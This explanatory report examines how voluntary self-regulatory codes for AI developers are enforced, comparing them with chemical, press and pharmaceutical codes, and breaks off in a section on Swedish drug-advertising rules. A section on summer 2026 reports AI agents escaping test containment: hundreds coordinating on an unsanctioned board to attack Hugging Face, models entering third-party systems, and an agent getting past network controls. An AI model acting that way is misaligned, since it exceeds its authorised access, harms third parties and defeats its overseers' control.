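# Enforcing industry self-regulatory codes for AI developers

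## What is an industry self-regulatory code, and what does enforcing one involve?

An industry self-regulatory code is a set of conduct rules that firms in an industry write or adopt for themselves and agree to follow. Chemical makers, drug companies, newspapers and advertisers have worked under such codes for decades. AI developers have started signing them too, including the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, and three developers plan a self-regulatory body, an organisation that administers a code and decides whether a member has broken it. Signing a code takes little work, but holding members to it requires enforcement procedures, and much of the argument over whether codes work is about those procedures.

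### Codes and their neighbours

The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) describes self-regulation in much the same way: businesses, unions, NGOs or associations adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". (The institutions later drafted a replacement, as the digital-rights group EDRi noted, so the text is useful for its wording and not as current law.)

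An industry self-regulatory code differs from a company policy, a technical standard and a statute in who writes the rules and who can punish a breach. A company's own policy binds only that company, which can rewrite it at will. Potoski and Prakash report in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that Ford required its suppliers to hold an environmental certificate. Ford could have dropped that requirement without asking anybody. A technical standard is a specification that any organisation may adopt, and a firm can meet one without making any agreement with its competitors. The certificate Ford required shows that a supplier meets ISO 14001, a standard in which the International Organization for Standardization sets out how to run an environmental management system. A statute, such as the US Clean Air Act, binds every plant in its scope whether or not the owner agreed, and government inspectors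 can penalise the owner.

In co-regulation, which falls between an industry code and a statute, firms help write or run the rules and a public authority can enforce them. The US nuclear industry comes close to this. Its operators run their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the institute twice passed its assessments to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

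Responsible Care is the purest example of a self-regulatory code and the one scholars have studied most. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes of practice, which together listed over 100 management practices, but it lacked most of the mechanisms needed to penalize members that broke the rules.

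### From a broken rule to a penalty

An invented AI developer, Larch, has signed a code that requires it to give outside testers the final version of a model for at least thirty days before release. Larch gives the testers a model for thirty days, trains it for another week to fix some complaints, and releases the changed model without sending it back to them.

Larch has broken the code only because the rule specifies the final version and a number of days. If the code had asked for "appropriate external testing", Larch could credibly say it had done some. Responsible Care's pollution code had this problem. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no level, and King and Lenox point out that a chemical company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

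Next, somebody has to notice the breach. The testers might see that the released model behaves differently from theirs, an employee might report the extra week, or the self-regulatory body might audit Larch's training records. If the body relies on Larch's own annual report, the breach will probably go unnoticed. Chemical companies assessed their own progress under Responsible Care and submitted results signed by their chief executives, and the association did not require a third party to check them.

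Somebody must then decide whether Larch broke the code. Larch will argue that a week of extra training is maintenance and that the testers had essentially the final version. That argument has some merit, and if nobody has the authority to reject it, the dispute will end as an argument in the press. The chemical association's board consisted of chemical executives. The body that three AI developers plan raises the question of whether to have a mixed board instead, with industry members, independent experts, and public members who neither work in the industry nor serve as technical experts.

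Suppose the board finds against Larch. It then needs a sanction, which is any penalty an enforcer imposes for a breach, from a published ruling to a fine or expulsion. A board member of the chemical association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for that reason.

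The ruling should then be published. If it stays private, Larch's customers and insurers cannot react to it, and the other signatories don't learn what counts as a breach. The association believed in private shame instead, expecting that a chief executive whose company's poor results were shown to other chief executives would fix them. That may be true, but outsiders can't check.

An appeal process is easy to leave out, but a code needs one because boards make mistakes. Larch's log may be wrong, and the testers may have had the right version. If a wrongly punished firm can't appeal, its only remedy is to resign, which a voluntary code allows. Whoever hears the appeal also needs some independence from the industry, or firms that lose before the board will win on appeal.

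Strength at one link does not make up for a gap at another. If nobody detects the extra week of training, Larch pays nothing, even if the fine is doubled. Regulators have drawn up a similar list from experience. *Industry Self-Regulation* (Reicin, 2023) quotes a 2014 speech by Maureen Ohlhausen, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, who said successful schemes should have clear requirements, active monitoring, effective enforcement, a way to resolve conflicts, transparency and enough independence from industry. Reicin runs an organisation that administers such schemes and has an interest in their reputation, but the list is Ohlhausen's.

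### Why firms sign

Firms in one industry share a reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox cite industry polling in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Except for those living within a few miles of a plant, people did not tell one chemical company from another. A firm in that position cannot protect its reputation unless its competitors are careful too, and a code is a way of asking them to be. Barnett and King found some evidence that a self-regulatory institution reduced the harm spilling over from its participants to the rest of the industry. Nash observes that trade associations in the United States took on the role of regulator only in industries that the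 public and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe.

The other big motive is the hope of avoiding legislation. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* argues that the chemical industry, through its association, improved its environmental conduct to discourage new rules that would have raised its costs. Critics tend to call the code a sham for that reason alone. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, accept that some programmes are shams but don't judge any of them by its founders' motives, because a programme that began as a way to head off regulation can become more serious. Responsible Care did change. By 2002, an industry spokesman told The Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme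 with third-party verification.

### Why they then break their word

The benefits that lead a firm to sign a code also give it a reason to leave compliance to others. In a made-up example, six developers sign the thirty-day rule. Each time a developer keeps it, the delay costs that developer 10 and raises the industry's standing by 30, which the six share equally, 5 each. If all six comply, each receives 30 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 20. If Larch alone cheats, it receives 25 from the other five and bears no cost. Larch therefore does better by cheating, and so does each of the others, but if they all cheat, they all end up with zero. Taking a share of a collective benefit without contributing to it is called free riding. A firm can free-ride by never signing, or by signing and quietly not complying, which the literature on codes usually calls shirking.

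Policing matters less when a firm receives a large share of the benefit. If two developers split the 30, each gets back 15 for its 10 and complies without anyone watching. The same goes for a single firm so large or so visible that it receives a third or more of the benefit. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Reicin cites a 2021 paper on digital platforms by Michael Cusumano, Annabelle Gawer and David Yoffie, who concluded that self-regulation works best among a small number of fairly similar firms. Frontier AI has few developers, which counts in favour of a code there, but they also compete hard on release dates, which raises the cost of complying above 10.

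Adverse selection is the tendency of a weakly enforced code to attract firms that want the good name it gives them without doing what it requires. A developer with a poor safety record gains more from membership than one with a clean record, and if nobody checks compliance, joining requires almost nothing of either. After an accident, the firm with the poor record can point to its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. Kayser describes a common type of weak programme, "commit-and-report", which requires little beyond a public pledge and a report, and which has trouble keeping out companies that join symbolically and never intend to meet the goals.

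King and Lenox found that chemical firms in the Responsible Care programme improved no faster than non-members after it started, and in some models they improved more slowly. Members were also dirtier than their peers to begin with. The study tested whether a code can work without formal penalties. Some sociologists, less pessimistic than economists, think it may, because firms that meet regularly might shame each other, absorb new norms and copy each other's better methods. King and Lenox used US government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with what its size and line of business would predict.

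Members' slower improvement is weak evidence, because it lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They also allow that members may have reported their emissions more honestly. The evidence on adverse selection is also weaker than it first looks. The association imposed Responsible Care on its existing members, so the firms that were dirty in 1990 may already have belonged before the program began, and King and Lenox saw no rush of polluters to join afterwards. The study still found that six years of meetings, guidance and peer pressure produced no visible advantage for members, in an industry whose total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade anyway.

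### Clubs and their swords

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed the theory that researchers now commonly use to compare such programmes. They treat a voluntary programme as a club whose members share the benefit of its good reputation. Outsiders can't use that reputation, and one member's use of it doesn't spoil it for the rest. The cost of membership is mainly the cost of following the rules, which benefit the public through, for example, cleaner air or safer products.

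Whether the bargain holds depends on the club's standards and its rules against shirking. The standards set how much members must do. Strict standards make the club's name more valuable but discourage firms from joining. If every firm can join, the public learns nothing about a firm from its membership. Potoski and Prakash call the rules against shirking "swords" and list three: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. A quick way to grade a programme is to check which of these it has. In the 1990s, Responsible Care had no outside audits and never used the sanction it had. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that every club needs all three swords, since monitoring costs money and the right mix depends on the members and the audience.

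In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash class ISO 14001 as a programme with weak monitoring and sanctioning. They compared about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those that joined complied with government regulations better than they would have otherwise, even after allowing for their earlier records. This result counts against the view that only heavy penalties matter. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that the outside auditor restrains firms that would cheat on purpose and that the management system catches violations caused by ignorance, but they had no direct evidence of the mechanism. ISO 14001 also differs from Responsible Care in many other ways, so the contrast suggests that an outside check is worth having but falls well short of proving it.

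Club theory also suggests that mixed boards, besides deciding cases, can make it harder for a code's sponsors to weaken its rules. Because reputations fade slowly, sponsors can build one with strict rules and then quietly loosen them, and outsiders are right to suspect trade associations of this in particular. Sponsors can limit their own ability to do this by giving outsiders authority over the rules or by requiring a supermajority to change them. The US forestry industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative set up an External Review Board of 18 independent experts, but environmental groups continued to attack the scheme.

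### Strength and credibility

Enforcement strength is how likely a breach is to be found and penalised, and how large the penalty is relative to what the firm gained by the breach. A code is credible if an informed outsider has reason to expect signatories to follow it even when they would gain by breaking it. Stronger enforcement usually makes a code more credible, but credibility also depends on whether the enforcement will last and on the law behind the code. If signatories can vote next spring to abolish an excellent enforcement system, the code is strong today but not very credible. A code with modest powers of its own may be credible because the law behind it is good. Tremblay-Boire, Prakash and Gugerty make this point in *Regulation by Reputation* about charities, whose voluntary schemes have to be judged together with the public law around them.

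The number of rulings under a code is not a reliable measure of its strength unless the number of breaches is also known, though people often use it because it is easy to find. Forty rulings a year might cover nearly every breach or one in a hundred. Similarly, Responsible Care's record of zero expulsions is what would have resulted if every member had fully complied.

The maximum fine is also misleading because a firm weighs a penalty by its chance of having to pay it. A $100 million fine imposed one time in a thousand carries about as much weight as a certain fine of $100,000. Pollution reporting has this problem even when the state enforces it. The Smart Prosperity Institute notes that many firms under-report their emissions mainly because the chance of detection and the penalty are both usually low. You also can't tell from the size of a fine how much the firm made by breaking the rule.

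Measuring whether a code works requires independent evidence of how members behave, which is scarce. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compared more than 400 programmes, found that weak monitoring lets members shirk even where the standards are strong, and that outsiders have difficulty telling such programmes from better ones. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's failings only because federal law already required both member and non-member chemical plants to report their toxic emissions. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

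## Which codes have AI developers signed, and have they kept them?

AI developers have signed four cross-company codes since 2023: a set of commitments to the Biden White House, a second set at a summit in Seoul, an accord with President Trump, and a declaration in Paris. Several of them also run an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. They have kept some of their promises but not others. As of early December 2026, no company is known to have been found in breach or sanctioned under any of these codes. This is unsurprising because none of the codes gave an outside body the job of deciding whether a company was in breach.

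### The early pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. More joined over the following year. FedScoop, in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, listed sixteen signatories, including firms such as Adobe and Salesforce that are better known for putting AI into their software than for training the largest models. The companies promised to test their models for security before release, partly with outside testers, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. They also agreed to let outsiders report flaws, to find ways to mark AI-generated content, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research harms to society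 and to use AI on large public problems.

Hardly any of these commitments included a number or a date, so a company could claim to have done external testing after one afternoon with one outside tester.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, but a change of president put that in doubt. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only a handful publicly said they would. Inflection AI said its commitments remained. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, though both went on doing much of what they had promised. When a code has an administrator, a firm is a member until it resigns. These commitments had no administrator, so nobody could say for certain which firms still considered themselves bound.

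Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. These commitments improved on those of 2023 because they were more specific, and an outsider can check whether a company has published a framework by a given date. Their weakness was that each company chose its own thresholds.

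The Frontier Model Forum is the closest the industry has come to a standing organisation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement lists its aims as advancing safety research, identifying best practices, and working with governments, academics and civil society. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and are "dedicated to frontier model safety", according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023).

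The Frontier Model Forum's members govern it. The founders planned an executive board to run the Forum and an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help with strategy, so any outsiders would only advise the companies making the decisions. Company control matters less here than it would in a real self-regulatory body, because the Forum's founding aims include neither a code of conduct for members nor a complaints procedure. Three developers now plan a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI to do that kind of self-regulatory work.

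### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is one page long, and the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of it.

The accord has four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that a company uses to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls are working and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal. The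 third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

The arrangement is similar to those used in banks. It is sensible and covers more of the steps between a broken rule and a remedy than the 2023 commitments did, but nothing outside the company enforces it. The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties, no government agency to supervise compliance and no certification process. It sets no qualifications for auditors and no methods for their tests, and it lets each company keep the audit report private. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious.

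Suppose Larch, the invented developer from the previous section, had signed the accord. Its auditor discovers that the system meant to stop models from reaching the internet during tests fails about once a week, and reports this to Larch's internal team and the board committee. The committee should make sure Larch fixes it. If the directors decide the fix can wait until after a release, the accord gives the auditor nobody else to tell, and Larch's customers and competitors have no way of finding out.

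The accord's wording is also soft. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that it only suggests that companies "should" put the four layers in place, although the signatories later describe themselves as committed to doing so. She also reports that the accord was meant to avoid new government rules, a familiar motive for such codes, at a time when more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who favoured stricter rules.

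Trump called the accord "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* takes this to mean a public promise backed by political and reputational pressure. That reading has some merit, but the pressure will be weak if the audits stay private.

For some signatories, the accord added less than it appears to. Eastland reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had already promised to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI had also had a safety committee since 2024, but heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how that committee could be independent if all its members also sit on the company's board. The accord doesn't resolve this, because it defines its top layer as a committee of the board. It also doesn't define "independent", which may mean directors who are not executives, as it often does in company law.

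The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord. It argues that the accord gives companies flexibility in a field where detailed rules would quickly go out of date, and that federal agencies can hold companies to their public promises. But it asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are "robust", and what would happen to a new developer that never signed. The accord doesn't specify the agency or document. A developer that never signed has no obligations under the accord, though Cato thinks courts might in time treat the four layers as the industry's standard of care.

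On 3 December 2026 the signatories accepted several deadlines, according to a White House statement carried by CNA (2026). The statement followed a meeting between the administration's AI task force and the six companies, with SpaceX representing xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

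These dates are the easiest part of the arrangement to check. In the new year, a journalist can ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor and get a yes or a no. The dates are also easy to meet. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve and meet the deadline before any auditing had begun, and there is no deadline for a first audit report. The auditor may be in place a month before the standards are, so it isn't clear what it would audit against, at least in January. The standards are also internal, so the six companies may end up with six different minimums.

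The task force is temporary. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October with a 120-day window. That window ends in mid-February, about two weeks after the last of the deadlines. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk that covers "model control and accountability", so it may still recommend something firmer.

The administration has a separate voluntary framework for evaluating models, which it reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August 2026. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration would keep the text private, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller developers. A secret standard may improve how companies test their models, but it can't make the companies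 more credible to outsiders, who can't tell whether a company has met it.

### The Paris call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, President Macron of France gathered governments and companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which drew on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, the signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, four civil-society groups and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an endorsing government. Japan took part in the meeting but is not on the Canadian list.

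The commitments are broader than the accord's. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account. Developers agreed to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build in ways to shut them off, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments and developers agreed to work together on a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to malicious use and loss of control (a system acting outside the control of the people who run it), and to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

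The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which goes beyond anything in the accord. If they build the repository, outsiders could compare different developers' models, which is nearly impossible when each company reports in its own way.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French communiqué has no timetable and no sanctions, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the text, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". "Never" is probably too strong, but he is right that nobody is responsible for following up.

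Coverage is also uneven. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both it and the accord. The other four signatories of the accord made no promise about a public repository, and eight of the ten companies that signed the Paris call have no deadline for hiring an auditor.

| Code | Who monitors | Who decides on a breach | What sanction follows | What companies publish |
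|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody officially; journalists and academics did it unasked | Nobody | None | Reports on model capabilities and limits; updates on progress are optional |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody officially; outside researchers count the frameworks | Nobody; each company sets its own risk thresholds | None | A safety framework |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Nobody; it has no code for members to break | Nobody | None | Research and best practices |
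| White House accord, September 2026 | The company's internal team and the auditor it hires | The company's own board committee reviews compliance | None | A process for internal controls, due by 31 December 2026; no duty to publish audits |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Independent experts evaluate models; nobody yet monitors compliance | Nobody | None | Known risks, and non-sensitive evaluation results in a planned repository |

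*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes from political theory the idea that an organisation is accountable only if outsiders can observe its conduct, a competent body can make it justify that conduct, and that body can impose consequences. The codes in the table do something to meet the first condition but almost nothing to meet the other two, with the accord's board committees the one partial exception. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and considers the voluntary commitments of frontier developers the weakest institutional design of the six. His ratings are one person's judgment, as he admits, but none of the other five seems as weak.

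### How the companies did

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure whether AI companies kept commitments they had signed. It scored all sixteen signatories of the eight 2023 commitments against a detailed rubric, using what each company had publicly disclosed about its own behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero there, so the other five averaged about 54%.

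The method measures disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so scores zero, and security staff have decent reasons for keeping quiet. A company that tests its models badly but writes about it at length can score well. The 17% is therefore poor evidence that thieves could steal the models, though it is good evidence that outsiders can't tell whether they could. The overall average also mixes frontier developers with companies that mostly build on other people's models, and some of the commitments never fit those companies well. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their promises without being asked, and in a form that others can verify.

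Journalists also found mixed results. According to FedScoop's summary, MIT Technology Review saw some progress by mid-2024 on red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its flaws), cybersecurity and watermarking, but less on public reporting of what systems can do and on ways for third parties to report problems. FedScoop cautions that it isn't clear the companies did these things only because of the pledge, and the same caution applies to nearly all evidence of this kind. For example, a developer also has commercial reasons to find its model's flaws before its customers do.

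Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because signatories had to publish a frontier safety policy by a set date. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) the month after the deadline. It lists twelve developers with published policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. That is twelve of the twenty signatories, and xAI's policy was a draft. Mistral AI, which signed the Paris call the year after Seoul, wasn't on the list.

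Nobody made the eight late companies explain the delay. The Paris summit of February 2025 was the obvious occasion, since all the companies had promised their frameworks for that meeting. But *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the programme included no follow-up with them. The eight therefore faced no penalty for being late, and the twelve that delivered got no particular credit.

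The best-known dispute about the Seoul commitments concerns Google. In March 2025 it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks. Google published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. It said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

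Whether Google or its critics were right depends mostly on whether an "experimental" model that the public can use counts as released. The critics have the better argument, because a model's risks depend on who can use it, whatever its label. Google does have a point that developers need some way to try things out. The critics' case might have been stronger still under the 2023 White House text, in which companies promised reports for all significant new public releases. But neither code gave anyone the authority to decide what "released" means, so the next developer that wants to release a model quickly can use Google's argument again.

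The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than any single code. The institute's staff gather evidence on each company from public documents and an optional questionnaire, and sort it into indicators under headings such as risk assessment and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then gives each company a letter grade for each heading, and the overall grade is their average. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or a D-. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

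The panel graded companies against its own idea of good practice, which is stricter than anything the companies signed, so a D doesn't show that a company broke a code. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, and a different panel might grade more leniently. The companies' ranking is probably more informative than their letter grades. Still, outsiders rarely compare developers on one scale, and this comparison exists because a private charity funded it.

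### When keeping a promise became expensive

The real test of a code is whether a developer stops work on a model when the code requires it, because stopping could make the developer lose its place in the market, while publishing a framework takes some staff time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the most demanding example. It committed Anthropic to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate for the capabilities of the model it was building. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that dropped this pledge. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version did add public risk reports and a public safety roadmap.

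Anthropic was entitled to rewrite its own company policy, but it is less clear whether the change is compatible with the commitments made in Seoul. Anthropic and the other signatories had agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. On a plain reading, a developer that will carry on because a rival is close behind has qualified that promise. Anthropic could answer that the thresholds were always its own to define, and that it can define them in light of what competitors are doing because stopping alone may leave the world no safer. The point about stopping alone is a serious argument, but if developers can define their own thresholds this freely, the Seoul wording did little to bind them. No body existed to decide whether the change broke the commitment, and none has ruled on it.

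The episode reflects competitive pressure more than Anthropic's character. A company that pauses alone faces a severe free-rider problem, because its competitors can use the time to overtake it. A pledge to pause only when comfortably ahead is roughly what one would expect from a firm that takes the risk seriously and doesn't believe the others will stop too. For codes, the episode shows that an unconditional promise to accept a large competitive disadvantage lasted about two and a half years when nothing held competitors to the same promise.

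The other test came in the summer of 2026, when AI systems under evaluation broke into other people's computers. In July a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered third-party systems without authorisation from test environments, and Meta has reported an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. PYMNTS reported that some of the affected organisations never noticed the intrusions.

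These incidents did not clearly break any code. The agents got loose during evaluations, which the companies had promised to run before releasing models. The 2023 and 2024 commitments had no specific rule about containing a model during testing, probably because few people drafting them expected the danger to come from the tests. The companies had promised in general terms to manage severe risks, and one could argue that they broke that promise, but a company can easily claim to have met such a general duty.

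The accord's phrase about models that hack or access systems "in unintended ways" responds directly to the incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. It is also better drafted than most of the accord, because companies are to *ensure* that such things do not happen, and a control that sometimes fails would not be enough. Another break-in in 2027 would look like a breach of the text, but only the directors of the company concerned would have a role in reviewing it.

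The companies did take costly action of their own that summer. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent got past OpenAI's network controls on 20 September, the company paused training of its most capable models and other work in which those models use tools. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

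All of these steps came before the accord, the last by one day, and long before the Paris call, so neither can have compelled them. The Seoul commitments were in force and may have covered the steps, but the companies' public explanations relied on their own safeguards and test results, and no outside body ordered the steps. Fear of regulators, customers and lawsuits may have been a large part of the motivation. The US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the big developers, for instance, had been under way for weeks before the accord.

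The pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety, but they are weak evidence that codes work. A company that chooses to pause also chooses when to resume, and OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It might judge that well, but a competitor cannot check, and has no assurance that it would get the same treatment if it paused too.

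### What the codes spread

Defenders of voluntary codes reply that looking for sanctions misses the point, because codes spread good habits without fines. They argue that once a few respected companies publish a safety framework and a summit asks every company for one, not having one becomes embarrassing, and staff who always wanted one have a deadline they can use to press their managers. This is close to what the sociologists hoped for from Responsible Care.

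Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this view. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. By the Seoul summit there were three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ten months later there were twelve, and several of the new ones came out within days of the February 2025 deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. The close timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is reasonable to think that the Seoul commitments influenced at least when companies published their frameworks, and probably led some companies to write one at all.

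The frameworks have also affected what developers do. OpenAI restricted access to the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 after concluding that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its own framework. It might have done so without a written threshold, but deciding against it would have been easier to justify. This supports frameworks more than the Seoul code, however, since OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, five months before the summit.

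External evaluation has developed similarly. The 2023 commitments described it loosely, and a few developers then offered it individually. By the autumn of 2026, six companies had committed to it in the accord and ten in Paris. A company that refused all outside evaluation would now look strange. The industry's view of what is normal has changed without any penalties.

The practices that spread were mostly the easy ones, such as publishing a framework. Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests that disclosing how a company protects its model weights did not spread as quickly, and the company best known for promising to stop work on a dangerous model regardless of what competitors did has weakened that promise. A framework is also easier to copy than to follow. METR could establish what the twelve policies had in common because they were public, but a published policy doesn't show whether a company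 kept to it in a busy week before a launch. Companies also revise their policies. The METR web edition of the same study already lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's. Revision is healthy when a developer has learned something, but it can also remove a promise.

It is getting harder to credit voluntary codes with new frameworks, because lawmakers have begun to ask for similar documents, starting in Europe with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The clearest evidence of the codes' effect comes from the ten months after the Seoul summit. The code signed there set a deadline and a checkable task but no penalty. Nine new frameworks followed in those ten months, while about eight signatories missed the deadline.

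## How do mixed boards enforce codes in other industries, and how strong is the result?

Drug companies, newspapers, advertisers and stockbrokers, unlike AI developers, answer to bodies that decide whether a firm has broken its industry's code. Some of these bodies are more than fifty years old, and most have mixed boards. They issue rulings steadily, but the consequences for firms vary widely. The main British press regulator has never fined a newspaper, while the regulator of American brokers can end a broker's career.

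### Drug advertising in Sweden

European Union law bans companies from advertising prescription medicines to the public and from promoting a medicine for uses outside its licence. The US Food and Drug Administration polices drug promotion directly, while Sweden and Britain leave much of that work to bodies created by the drug industry. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, call this "delegated" self-regulation because the national medicines agencies have handed over part of their legal duty.

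Sweden's pharmaceutical trade association, Lif, adopted its code in 1969, and two bodies have enforced it since 1974. The lower one is the information examiner (IGM in older accounts, IGN in recent case files), traditionally a physician with scientific training, whom Lif appoints to read drug promotion and rule on it. Companies must send the examiner copies of their printed promotion, mailings, internet advertisements and films. The examiner can then open a case without waiting for a complaint. In one Lif case file, for example, the examiner objected to a film that Daiichi Sankyo had sent in about the leukaemia drug Vanflyta.

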